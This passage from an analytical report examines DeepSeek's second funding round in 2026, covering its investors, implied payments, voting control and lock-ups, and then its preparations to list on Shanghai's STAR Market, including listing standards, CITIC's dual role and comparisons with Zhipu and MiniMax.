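The extra 10 billion in the reported valuation may be an addition error, since 605.5 and 615.5 differ by one digit. Or The Information's sources may have counted employee share options, which would not appear in registered capital until staff exercised them. Nobody has confirmed either explanation. Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding cited by Sacra, lists $15.9 billion raised at a $90 billion valuation, but that second figure looks too heavily rounded to resolve the discrepancy.

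The registry does not record what anyone paid, and Tencent's registered contribution to Hangzhou Chengyan is about a thirtieth of the 10 billion yuan it reportedly invested. If the partners paid 104.5 billion yuan in total, in proportion to their registered contributions, Tencent paid 10.0 billion, China Mobile 8.0 billion, Monolith 7.5 billion and the social media company Xiaohongshu 1.0 billion. That total is plausible because investors tend to commit round sums, and a noticeably different total would make nearly all of these amounts uneven.

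### The investors

STAR Market Daily lists a single Tencent holding of 9.5653% of the partnership and three holdings by funds backed by the battery maker CATL, of 4.9198%, 4.4410% and 0.2045%. The CATL funds' combined share equals Tencent's, and the two groups together hold 19.1%. Yicai Global wrote that Tencent entities and the three funds "each contributed about 9.6 percent", which is correct if the three funds are counted as one group.

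The table covers all 31 outside partners. The payments are calculated from a total of 104.5 billion yuan, and the stakes from the partnership's 17.265% of DeepSeek.

| Investor | Share of partnership | Implied payment (billion yuan) | Implied share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 10.0 | 1.65% |
| CATL (three funds combined) | 9.57% | 10.0 | 1.65% |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.32% |
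| CITIC Securities Investment | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.32% |
| Monolith | 7.17% | 7.5 | 1.24% |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5.0 | 0.83% |
| Boyu, CPE, Loyal Valley, Shixiang and Shixi (each) | 3.35% | 3.5 | 0.58% |
| IDG Capital | 3.32% | 3.5 | 0.57% |
| China Telecom, Meituan, Midea, vivo, Gaorong and Legend Capital (each) | 2.87% | 3.0 | 0.50% |
| Luxshare, an electronics manufacturer | 2.77% | 2.9 | 0.48% |
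| NetEase | 2.39% | 2.5 | 0.41% |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.60% | 1.7 | 0.28% |
| GigaDevice, Ctrip, Hengdian Capital, Hongzhuo Capital and a CICC fund (each) | 1.43% | 1.5 | 0.25% |
| Geely and Xiaohongshu (each) | 0.96% | 1.0 | 0.17% |
| Second CICC entity | 0.48% | 0.5 | 0.08% |

The payments match the amounts The Information reported for Tencent, CATL, Monolith and the private equity firm Boyu. The number of investors also matches. The 31 partners include three CATL funds and two entities of the investment bank CICC, so they represent 28 investors, and the state AI fund brings the total to 29.

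Some first-round investors increased their stakes in the second round. The round diluted every earlier stake by 17.4%, which cut Tencent's 2.85% from June to 2.35%, but its new purchase brings it to about 4.0%. CATL now has about 2.8% and Monolith 1.9%. JD.com, which invested in June, is not among the partners this time. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have their own leading models, stayed out of both rounds.

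Huxiu had heard that Liang required direct investors to put in at least 5 billion yuan, but according to the registry, only six investors in the table reached that amount. DeepSeek may have counted related investors together. Huxiu had also heard that the semiconductor investor Shixi planned to put in about 5 billion. Shixi's fund paid 3.5 billion, and GigaDevice, the chip company that started Shixi, paid another 1.5 billion, for a total of 5 billion. Even so, most of the others fell short, so any minimum had many exceptions.

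The Information also named the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors, but neither is a direct partner. Zhu also chairs GigaDevice, so their money may have come through GigaDevice's or Shixi's holding.

### State, venture and company money

TMTPost divided the round into 27% from state investors, 26.5% from venture capital and 41.9% from technology companies. These add up to 95.4%, with no explanation for the rest. TMTPost seems to have combined figures for different periods. According to Zhidongxi's fuller summary of the same story, state investors supplied 27% of the second round, while the technology companies' share of about 42% covers both rounds together.

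Sorting the investors in the table supports this. The next table groups Shixi and Hengdian with the companies and SMIC's fund with the state, and uses press figures for the first round.

| Source of money | Second round (billion yuan) | Share | Both rounds (billion yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 44.4 | 42% | 65.4 | 42% |
| State investors | 28.6 | 27% | 29.6 | 19% |
| Venture capital and private equity | 32.5 | 31% | 41.5 | 27% |
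| Liang Wenfeng | – | – | 20.0 | 13% |
| Total | 105.5 | 100% | 156.5 | 100% |

So venture capital and private equity firms provided about 31% of the second round. The 26.5% is their share of both rounds.

Even that overstates how much money came from professional investors, because companies put money into some of their funds. STAR Market Daily found 13 listed companies among the backers of Monolith's fund, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue, Zijin Mining and the AI chipmaker MetaX. Some companies had to invest through funds even after DeepSeek had accepted them. DeepSeek also turned down one backer that several funds had competed to sign up.

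The growth in state money is the clearest change from June, when it made up 2% of the total. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, which is also preparing DeepSeek's listing, provided more than half of the state money. The state investors put in 28.6 billion yuan altogether and received about 4.7% of DeepSeek.

### Votes and limits on selling

That 4.7% gives its holders almost no formal power. Investors in the second round again have no votes, Guo Wenqing reported for Chao News, a Chinese news outlet. They are limited partners in Hangzhou Chengyan. Liang controls that partnership through its manager, Hangzhou Chengce, which also manages the first-round partnership. He has given up his personal share in Hangzhou Chengyan, and Hangzhou Chengce's share has fallen from 83.33% to 0.0001%, but its power as manager does not depend on the size of its share.

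Only the state AI fund seems to have bought voting shares. If it took the 0.16% that the partnership did not take, it now holds about 0.39% of DeepSeek, and Liang controls the other 99.6%. DeepSeek increased its share capital by a fifth, but the sale reduced Liang's share of the votes by about a tenth of a percentage point.

He gave up far more of the company's value, but the higher price more than made up for it. On 27 October the Hurun rich list put his fortune at 280 billion yuan, close to the value of his DeepSeek stake at the June valuation. At the October price, the 67.42% stake that IT Home attributes to him would be worth about 408 billion yuan.

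It is less clear whether the five-year lock-up also covers the new investors. The press describes it as a term of the first round, and no outlet reports that the new investors agreed to it. Zhidongxi adds that the lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists.

Huxiu instead cites the securities regulator's rule that anyone who becomes a shareholder in the 12 months before a company applies to list must hold the shares for 36 months from purchase. If DeepSeek applies by October 2027, its new investors cannot sell before late 2029. Huxiu expects the first-round investors to wait until 2031, but they could sell from the middle of 2029 if a listing releases them from their contract and the 36-month rule also covers them.

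### Why DeepSeek doubled the round

The Information attributed the increase to the rising price of Nvidia's chips and a wish to hold money in reserve in case the AI boom ended.

More expensive Nvidia servers account for about 13 billion of the extra 55.5 billion yuan. Huxiu reports that Huawei also raised its prices, asking more than 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. That is over twice the $16,000-per-chip estimate AsiaAI.FYI used for DeepSeek's planned order. At Huawei's new price, the 160,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly wants would cost at least 40 billion yuan, about 7 to 13 billion more than in July. Together, the two price rises account for 20 to 27 billion yuan of the increase, or at most about half.

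The case for a reserve rests on the fall in the share prices of DeepSeek's listed rivals. Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June and closed at HK$484.80 on 20 October, a fall of 84%. MiniMax's shares also fell heavily. The Information attributed the declines partly to early investors selling once their lock-ups ended. A private company's valuation doesn't move every day, but the next investors to negotiate with DeepSeek would have looked at those prices.

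Raising the money early protected DeepSeek's earlier owners against a later fall in its value, in exchange for a smaller stake if the value rose. DeepSeek sold 105.5 billion yuan of shares at once, which left them with 82.6% of the company. If it had raised only 50 billion in October and the other 55.5 billion a year later, and its value had halved in between, they would have ended up with 75.6%, or 7 percentage points less. If its value had doubled, they would have kept 86.5%, or about 4 points more. Raising the full amount early also avoided the risk that nobody would invest after a crash.

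These reasons explain why DeepSeek wanted more money, but not why the target rose when it did. Server prices had been climbing for four months and Zhipu's shares had been falling since June, yet in late September the reported target was still 50 billion yuan. Within two weeks, investors had committed 80 billion. The Wall Street Journal and Yicai Global both attributed the increase to strong demand, which fits the timing better. Most likely DeepSeek already had uses for the money and found in early October that investors would provide it.

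Despite the high demand, DeepSeek kept the pre-money valuation at about 500 billion yuan and sold more shares instead of raising the price. To raise 105.5 billion yuan by selling only the planned 9.1%, it would have needed a pre-money valuation of 1,055 billion. Even at 500 billion, STAR Market Daily reports, some prospective investors worked out their returns after tax and other costs and decided to wait. DeepSeek also had a reason not to push for the highest price just before a listing, because its newest investors would face a loss if the shares started trading below the last private valuation.

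### Are the investors paying one another?

TMTPost reports that some people in the Chinese industry wonder whether money invested in AI is simply going round in a circle. Suppose a supplier invests 3 billion yuan in DeepSeek, and DeepSeek spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales and DeepSeek reports a successful funding round, but no money has come in from outside. A customer that invests in DeepSeek and then buys its services can similarly make the company it partly owns look more successful.

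Several investors sell, or could sell, things that DeepSeek needs. China Mobile and China Telecom run networks and data centres. SMIC makes chips, GigaDevice and CXMT make memory, and analysts cited by Huxiu think CATL invested because large computing clusters need so much energy. Including Shixi, these investors put in about 27.7 billion yuan, or 26% of the round. In turn, DeepSeek reportedly bought about 175 million yuan of shares in CXMT's IPO.

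But the criticism is weak when applied to DeepSeek's suppliers, because roughly three-quarters of the round came from investors outside this group and most of DeepSeek's computing spending will go to companies that did not invest. Its largest purchases are likely to be chips from Nvidia and Huawei, neither of which is among the disclosed investors. Some of the money paid to Huawei may reach SMIC, which reportedly makes Huawei's chips.

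It applies more strongly to customers, because investors value DeepSeek so highly relative to its revenue. The post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan is about 90 times the annualised revenue of 6.7 billion yuan ($1 billion) reported in September. If that multiple held, a customer that spent an extra 100 million yuan a year on DeepSeek's services would add about 9 billion yuan to the company's valuation. Xiaohongshu's 0.17% stake would gain only about 15 million yuan. Tencent's stake of about 4.0% would gain some 360 million yuan on paper, more than three times the extra annual spending.

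Tencent added DeepSeek's models to its Yuanbao chatbot and to WeChat's search in early 2025, more than a year before it invested. A person with knowledge of the deal told STAR Market Daily that some of the internet companies in the second round would also start doing business with DeepSeek.

The usual reply is that companies often invest in businesses they already want to work with, and that an order from a shareholder is still a real order if the shareholder needs the product. Tencent would also find it hard to turn its paper gain into cash. It probably can't sell its shares for about three years, and by then buyers may value DeepSeek at a much lower multiple. And Tencent doesn't have to pay DeepSeek to use its models, since it can run the open-weight versions on its own machines.

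The new stakes also can't have given the investors who joined in October a reason to inflate the September revenue figure, which came before the round closed. Tencent and the other first-round investors could have inflated it, but no report suggests that they did. The answer depends on how much of DeepSeek's revenue comes from its shareholders, which neither DeepSeek nor the press has published.

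## July to December 2026: preparing to list in Shanghai

DeepSeek was preparing for an IPO in Shanghai by mid-July 2026, and by September CITIC Securities, one of China's largest securities firms, was working on it. By early December, no news outlet had reported that DeepSeek had registered for pre-listing tutoring or applied to the exchange. In mid-November it was still a limited company, which cannot sell shares to the public. Reports of a listing early in 2027 therefore look too optimistic, though one later that year is feasible.

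The listing rules are public, and DeepSeek appears able to meet them. Its own plans have come out only through unnamed sources.

### The reports from July to November

Bloomberg first reported the listing plans on 14 July, as DeepSeek was opening its second funding round. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial reports by the end of December and planned to apply to list at the end of the year or early in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) adds that the company was talking to banks and hoped to start trading in 2027. Bloomberg's sources warned that the timetable could change.

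Some outlets wrote that Liang stopped this work after his remarks to investors leaked later that month. If he did, the work had resumed by 9 September, when Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities for a listing on the STAR Market. Reuters' two sources said the company wanted to begin the IPO process in 2026 but had not decided on the timing, amount or valuation, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026).

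The Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald gave a more cautious account on the same day. According to JRJ, which relayed the report, CITIC had started due diligence, the examination of a company's books and contracts, but the two sides had not signed a tutoring agreement. The newspaper's source also confirmed that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC. The word "hired" suggests that the work was further along than it was, but the two reports don't really conflict, because a company can engage a securities firm months before it signs the contract that it files with the regulator.

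The press also reported that DeepSeek planned to make Yan Wentao, of the venture capital firm GL Ventures, its first chief financial officer. A company needs one before it lists because someone has to take responsibility for the accounts in the prospectus.

According to TechNode, the Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible listing in early 2027. The latest confirmation of CITIC's role came on 19 November, when Guo Wenqing, recapping the second round for Chao News, cited a source who had told National Business Daily that the September reports were true.

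### The steps to a listing

Unitree, which also used CITIC, shows how long each step can take:

1. The company converts from a limited company into a joint-stock company, whose capital consists of equal shares. Unitree did this in May 2025.
2. It signs a tutoring agreement with a securities firm and registers with the local office of the securities regulator. The firm trains the directors and main shareholders in their legal duties and fixes weaknesses in the accounts, and the office then checks the result. Tutoring normally takes at least three months. Unitree registered in July 2025 and finished in November.
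3. The firm, now acting as sponsor, submits the prospectus and audited accounts to the exchange. The exchange accepted Unitree's application in March 2026.
4. The exchange sends written questions and publishes them with the company's answers, and its listing committee gives an opinion. Unitree passed on 1 June. If the exchange is satisfied, it forwards the file to the regulator, and if not, it ends the review, as the STAR Market's review rules put it in their 2020 version.
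5. The regulator registers the offering. Unitree waited about a month for this.
6. The company has a year to set a price and sell the shares. Unitree priced its IPO on 6 August and began trading on 19 August.

Unitree took about 13 months to go from registering for tutoring to its first day of trading, including five months after the exchange accepted its application. DeepSeek had not completed the first step by 17 November. Its registry entry, which it updated that day after the second round, still listed it as a limited company.

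If DeepSeek converts quickly, registers for tutoring in January 2027 and finishes in the minimum three months, it could apply in April. At Unitree's pace after that, it would start trading in September. If every step took as long as it did for Unitree, DeepSeek would list in February 2028.

The exchange can move much faster for a company it wants to list. In 2020, the chipmaker SMIC went from an accepted application to its first trade in about six weeks. Even at that speed, DeepSeek would not list before mid-May in this example. The Wall Street Journal's sources may have meant that DeepSeek would apply early in 2027, which would match what Bloomberg reported in July.

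DeepSeek could not have applied much sooner, partly because it was too young. Applicants must have been in business for three years, and a limited company that converts at the book value of its assets can count the years before conversion. DeepSeek was founded in July 2023, so it reached three years in July 2026, the month Bloomberg reported its plans.

### Which standard admits a company that loses money

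DeepSeek needs to satisfy only one of the STAR Market's several listing standards. Most reports assume it will use the fifth, which requires neither profit nor much revenue. Drug developers were the main users of this standard until June 2026, when the Shanghai Stock Exchange extended it to AI model companies (*SSE Issues Review Guidelines*, 2026). The exchange explained in its drafting notes that these companies must keep spending heavily on research, computing power and specialists before they can sell much.

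Applicants need an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, according to Shen's *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. DeepSeek's last valuation was about 150 times that. Applicants must also show a technological lead, results so far and the necessary official approvals, according to Lexis China's *SSE Issues the Fifth Listing Standard of the STAR Market* (2026).

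The guideline's requirement on results is the easy one for DeepSeek to meet. TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* explains that an applicant must have released at least one large model that customers use on a large scale, and DeepSeek has released several. TMTPost calls the guideline tailor-made for the company.

A technological lead could be harder to prove. The exchange's guideline calls for an advantage at the level of the industry's leaders. Evidence includes a model's size, its safety, its rankings in major tests over the past year, and progress in agents and in models that handle more than text. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored well above V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index in the summer, and DeepSeek was late to add image input to its main models. DeepSeek can't simply claim to be first, but it can cite its efficiency and how many people download its models.

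DeepSeek needs the fifth standard only if it applies before its 2026 accounts are ready. After that, it could also choose the fourth, which has no profit requirement either. The fourth requires an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest full year. DeepSeek's revenue was only about 48 million yuan in 2025, but it passed 300 million in the first seven months of 2026. Under the fourth standard, DeepSeek would have to argue much less about its technology.

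Under either standard, a company that lists before it has made a profit joins the STAR Market's "growth tier" and stays there until it meets the profitability requirement for leaving.

### Liang's votes after a listing

TMTPost argued in July that Liang would have to give up some control in order to list. It said the regulator and the exchange would ask how the investors' interests in his partnerships correspond to shares in the listed company, and the law would protect the new public shareholders.

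The November registry entry suggests that he can afford to. Ningbo Cheng'en, the older partnership he controls, holds 49.7020% of DeepSeek and Liang himself holds 25.6041%, according to Chuanguan News' *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026). The outside investors' two partnerships hold 24.3%, and the state AI fund has 0.39%. Suppose the exchange made Liang give every outside investor a vote, and DeepSeek then sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company. Liang would still control:

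(49.7020% + 25.6041%) × 0.9 = 67.8%

That is just over the two-thirds majority that Chinese law requires for the most important decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. If he also kept the votes of the investors' partnerships, he would have 89.6%.

Liang already controls DeepSeek, so he doesn't need shares with extra votes like those Wang Xingxing has at Unitree. The STAR Market allows such shares only if the holder is a director who has contributed greatly to the company. Each can carry at most ten times the votes of an ordinary share, and on some matters, such as choosing the auditor, every share carries one vote. The company must also be larger than an ordinary applicant, with an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan, or somewhat less if it has enough revenue. DeepSeek would qualify, but it would have to accept the extra conditions that come with these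 shares.

Many Chinese companies list with partnerships among their shareholders, so the partnerships are not an obstacle in themselves. The exchange will want to know who has invested through them, and Liang's team has already checked the investors in each fund.

Selling 10% of DeepSeek at the reported October valuation of 615.5 billion yuan would raise about 68 billion yuan, 11 times as much as Unitree's IPO. Companies with share capital above 400 million yuan must sell at least 10%, and smaller ones at least 25%. DeepSeek's registered capital is only 19.9 million yuan, but it can turn its other funds into share capital when it converts to a joint-stock company.

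### When the investors could sell

The first-round investors' five-year lock-up, which runs to about June 2031, reportedly ends early if DeepSeek lists. However, the STAR Market bars a controlling shareholder from selling shares, including those held indirectly, for 36 months after the listing. Since Liang's company manages the partnerships, the exchange would probably apply the same period to them, which would keep the investors from selling through them until it ends.

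If DeepSeek listed in September 2027, the partnerships could first sell shares in September 2030. That would be only about nine months earlier than the first-round investors' contract allows. These investors might have to wait longer if DeepSeek was losing money when it listed, because the exchange also limits sales by an unprofitable company's controlling shareholder in the fourth and fifth years after listing.

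The state AI fund again has better terms than investors who paid far more. It holds its shares directly, so the rule for controlling shareholders shouldn't apply to it. It is subject only to the lock-up for recent investors, which lasts 36 months from purchase, so it could sell its first-round shares in 2029.

Even after the restrictions end, the partnerships' manager decides when the partnerships sell their shares. Tencent and the other partners will therefore also depend on Liang to cash out, unless their agreements give them a right to do so. DeepSeek could avoid this by giving the partners shares directly before the listing, but no report mentions such a plan.

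### What a prospectus would reveal

DeepSeek would have to publish far more about itself than it ever has. TMTPost reports that applicants under the guideline disclose their user numbers, how much customers use their models, how the models rank by downloads and where businesses use them. A Chinese prospectus also contains three years of accounts and normally names the five largest customers and suppliers, with the amounts.

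The suppliers are the most delicate part. If DeepSeek bought restricted Nvidia chips, an honest account of its equipment could give American officials evidence against the company and its intermediaries. If it only rented them, the owners of the machines might appear among its main suppliers. Issuers can ask to withhold trade secrets and state secrets, and Korrun relied on trade secrecy when it left DeepSeek's finances out of its July filing. The exchange could let DeepSeek withhold suppliers' names for the same reason, but public investors would then know less about one of the main risks to the business. Since 2025, the STAR Market has also allowed certain technology companies to have their papers reviewed confidentially before they formally apply. Some earlier applicants have done this, but it only delays disclosure.

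The customer list would help show whether DeepSeek's shareholders are paying for part of its growth. A shareholder with 5% or more counts as a related party, and a listed company has to report its dealings with related parties separately. Tencent owns about 4.0%, so its purchases might appear only if it is one of the five largest customers. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, would count as a related party whatever it spent, because Liang controls both companies.

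### CITIC as sponsor and shareholder

CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing, and its group is also an investor in the company. Its subsidiary CITIC Securities Investment owns 7.65% of Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round partnership, according to STAR Market Daily. That holding gives the subsidiary about 1.3% of DeepSeek.

The size of this stake should not disqualify CITIC. STAR Market rules require a sponsor's subsidiary to buy some of the shares in an IPO, as the same subsidiary did at Unitree. When a sponsor's group owns more than a set percentage of the company, the rules require a review of the conflict and sometimes an unrelated firm as lead sponsor. That threshold was 7% for many years, and CITIC's stake is far below it.

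The timing could also be a problem. In 2016 the Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, barred securities firms' investment subsidiaries from buying into a company once the parent firm has signed on to tutor or sponsor it, or has in practice begun that work, whichever happens first. CITIC was already doing due diligence on 9 September, before DeepSeek closed the round on 22 October and Hangzhou Chengyan registered its new capital at the end of that month.

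If the due diligence counts as IPO work, and the rule still applies in that form, the exchange could ask whether the subsidiary invested too late. CITIC might answer that the subsidiary had committed earlier, or that the September work was for the investment rather than the IPO. The rule would also give both sides a reason to wait until the round closed before signing the tutoring agreement, although no report says this is why they waited.

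Ownership also affects CITIC's incentives. Its subsidiary paid about 8 billion yuan for the stake, while Unitree paid only about 200 million in fees for its entire IPO. A sponsor vouches for the prospectus, and CITIC would be doing so with a much larger financial interest in a high share price than in its fee. Disclosure would let buyers of the shares take this into account.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

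Two of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals have already listed in Hong Kong, Zhipu on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. The table gives Zhipu's share price, combining figures from JRJ and TMTPost with the October close.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price (HK$) | Multiple of issue price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | issue price | 116.20 | 1.0 |
| 22 June | peak | 2,980 | 25.6 |
| 8 July | close on the day early holders became free to sell | 1,825 | 15.7 |
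| 9 July | price of newly issued shares | 1,588 | 13.7 |
| 20 October | close | 484.80 | 4.2 |

Early investors could sell from 8 July, six months after the listing. The shares had already lost 39% since their peak, perhaps because traders expected those sales, and they fell another 73% by 20 October. Anyone who bought at the issue price still had more than four times their money, but institutions that bought the new shares in July had lost 69%.

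MiniMax's market value also soared and then fell sharply. If its early holders accepted the same six-month lock-up, they too became free to sell in the second week of July.

After its shares fell, Zhipu was valued at 16 times its annualised revenue, while the investors who joined DeepSeek in October paid about 90 times. The 19.78 million new shares Zhipu sold in July made up 4.25% of its enlarged capital, which implies a total of about 465 million shares. At the October close they were worth HK$226 billion, or about $29 billion, against annualised revenue of $1.8 billion. At the same multiple, DeepSeek, with $1 billion of annualised revenue, would be worth only $16 billion.

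Public investors may well pay a higher multiple for DeepSeek than for Zhipu, since DeepSeek is growing fast and is much better known. But the multiple would have to be much higher for October's investors to avoid a loss.

### Why list at all

Liang avoided listing DeepSeek for years. He turned down outside investors partly because he feared they would push the company to commercialise quickly and go public, according to Chao News' *DeepSeek首轮融资，谁是这场资本盛宴的座上宾？* (2026).

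The best-supported reason for Liang's change of mind is the need to keep staff. JRJ reports that before the first round, employees' options had come to look worthless while Zhipu's shares soared. Luo Fuli, a main contributor to V3, left for Xiaomi and a reported salary of at least 10 million yuan a year. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, went to ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan, and Wang Bingxuan, who had worked on DeepSeek's first large model, joined Tencent. According to JRJ's source, Liang hopes to use money from the IPO to offer staff stronger incentives.

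The two funding rounds have since put a price on the options, so a listing would mainly add the chance to sell. Staff couldn't sell right away, because shares issued before an IPO stay locked for at least a year. With a public share price, they would also see immediately when their options had lost their value, as options granted at Zhipu's June peak would have by October.

Raising money is a weaker reason to list for now. DeepSeek's two rounds brought in enough to cover more than eight years of infrastructure spending at the pace of early 2026, and the chip shortage limits how quickly it can increase that spending. If it stayed private, DeepSeek could keep its suppliers and research plans out of public view and wouldn't have to explain a bad quarter to shareholders.

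Waiting to list is also risky, because AI share prices could fall further and the exchange might become less willing to accept companies without profits. DeepSeek can prepare now and decide later, since neither pre-listing tutoring nor an application obliges it to sell shares.

### Why Shanghai

None of the reports gives DeepSeek's own reason for choosing Shanghai over Hong Kong, but timing is a likely factor. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong five months before the Shanghai exchange published its guideline for AI model companies. Bloomberg's report on DeepSeek came four weeks after the guideline.

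Price is another reason to list in Shanghai. At the end of its first day, Unitree traded at about 200 times its 2025 revenue. Robots are a different business and few of Unitree's shares were available to buy, but mainland investors were clearly willing to pay a lot for a famous technology company. A Shanghai listing also suits DeepSeek's shareholders, since state investors supplied 27% of the second round, and it gives the government a domestic success to promote.

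A large advantage of listing in Hong Kong would have been the speed of later share sales. Zhipu announced its July share sale the morning after its early holders became free to sell, and had HK$31.4 billion four days later. It planned to spend 55% on research and 30% on working capital and repaying short-term debts from buying computing power. In Shanghai, a listed company normally needs the exchange's review and the regulator's registration before it can issue new shares, which can take months. Hong Kong dollars are also easier to spend abroad, where DeepSeek might want to rent computing power, though it can pay for Huawei's chips and a data centre in Inner Mongolia in yuan.
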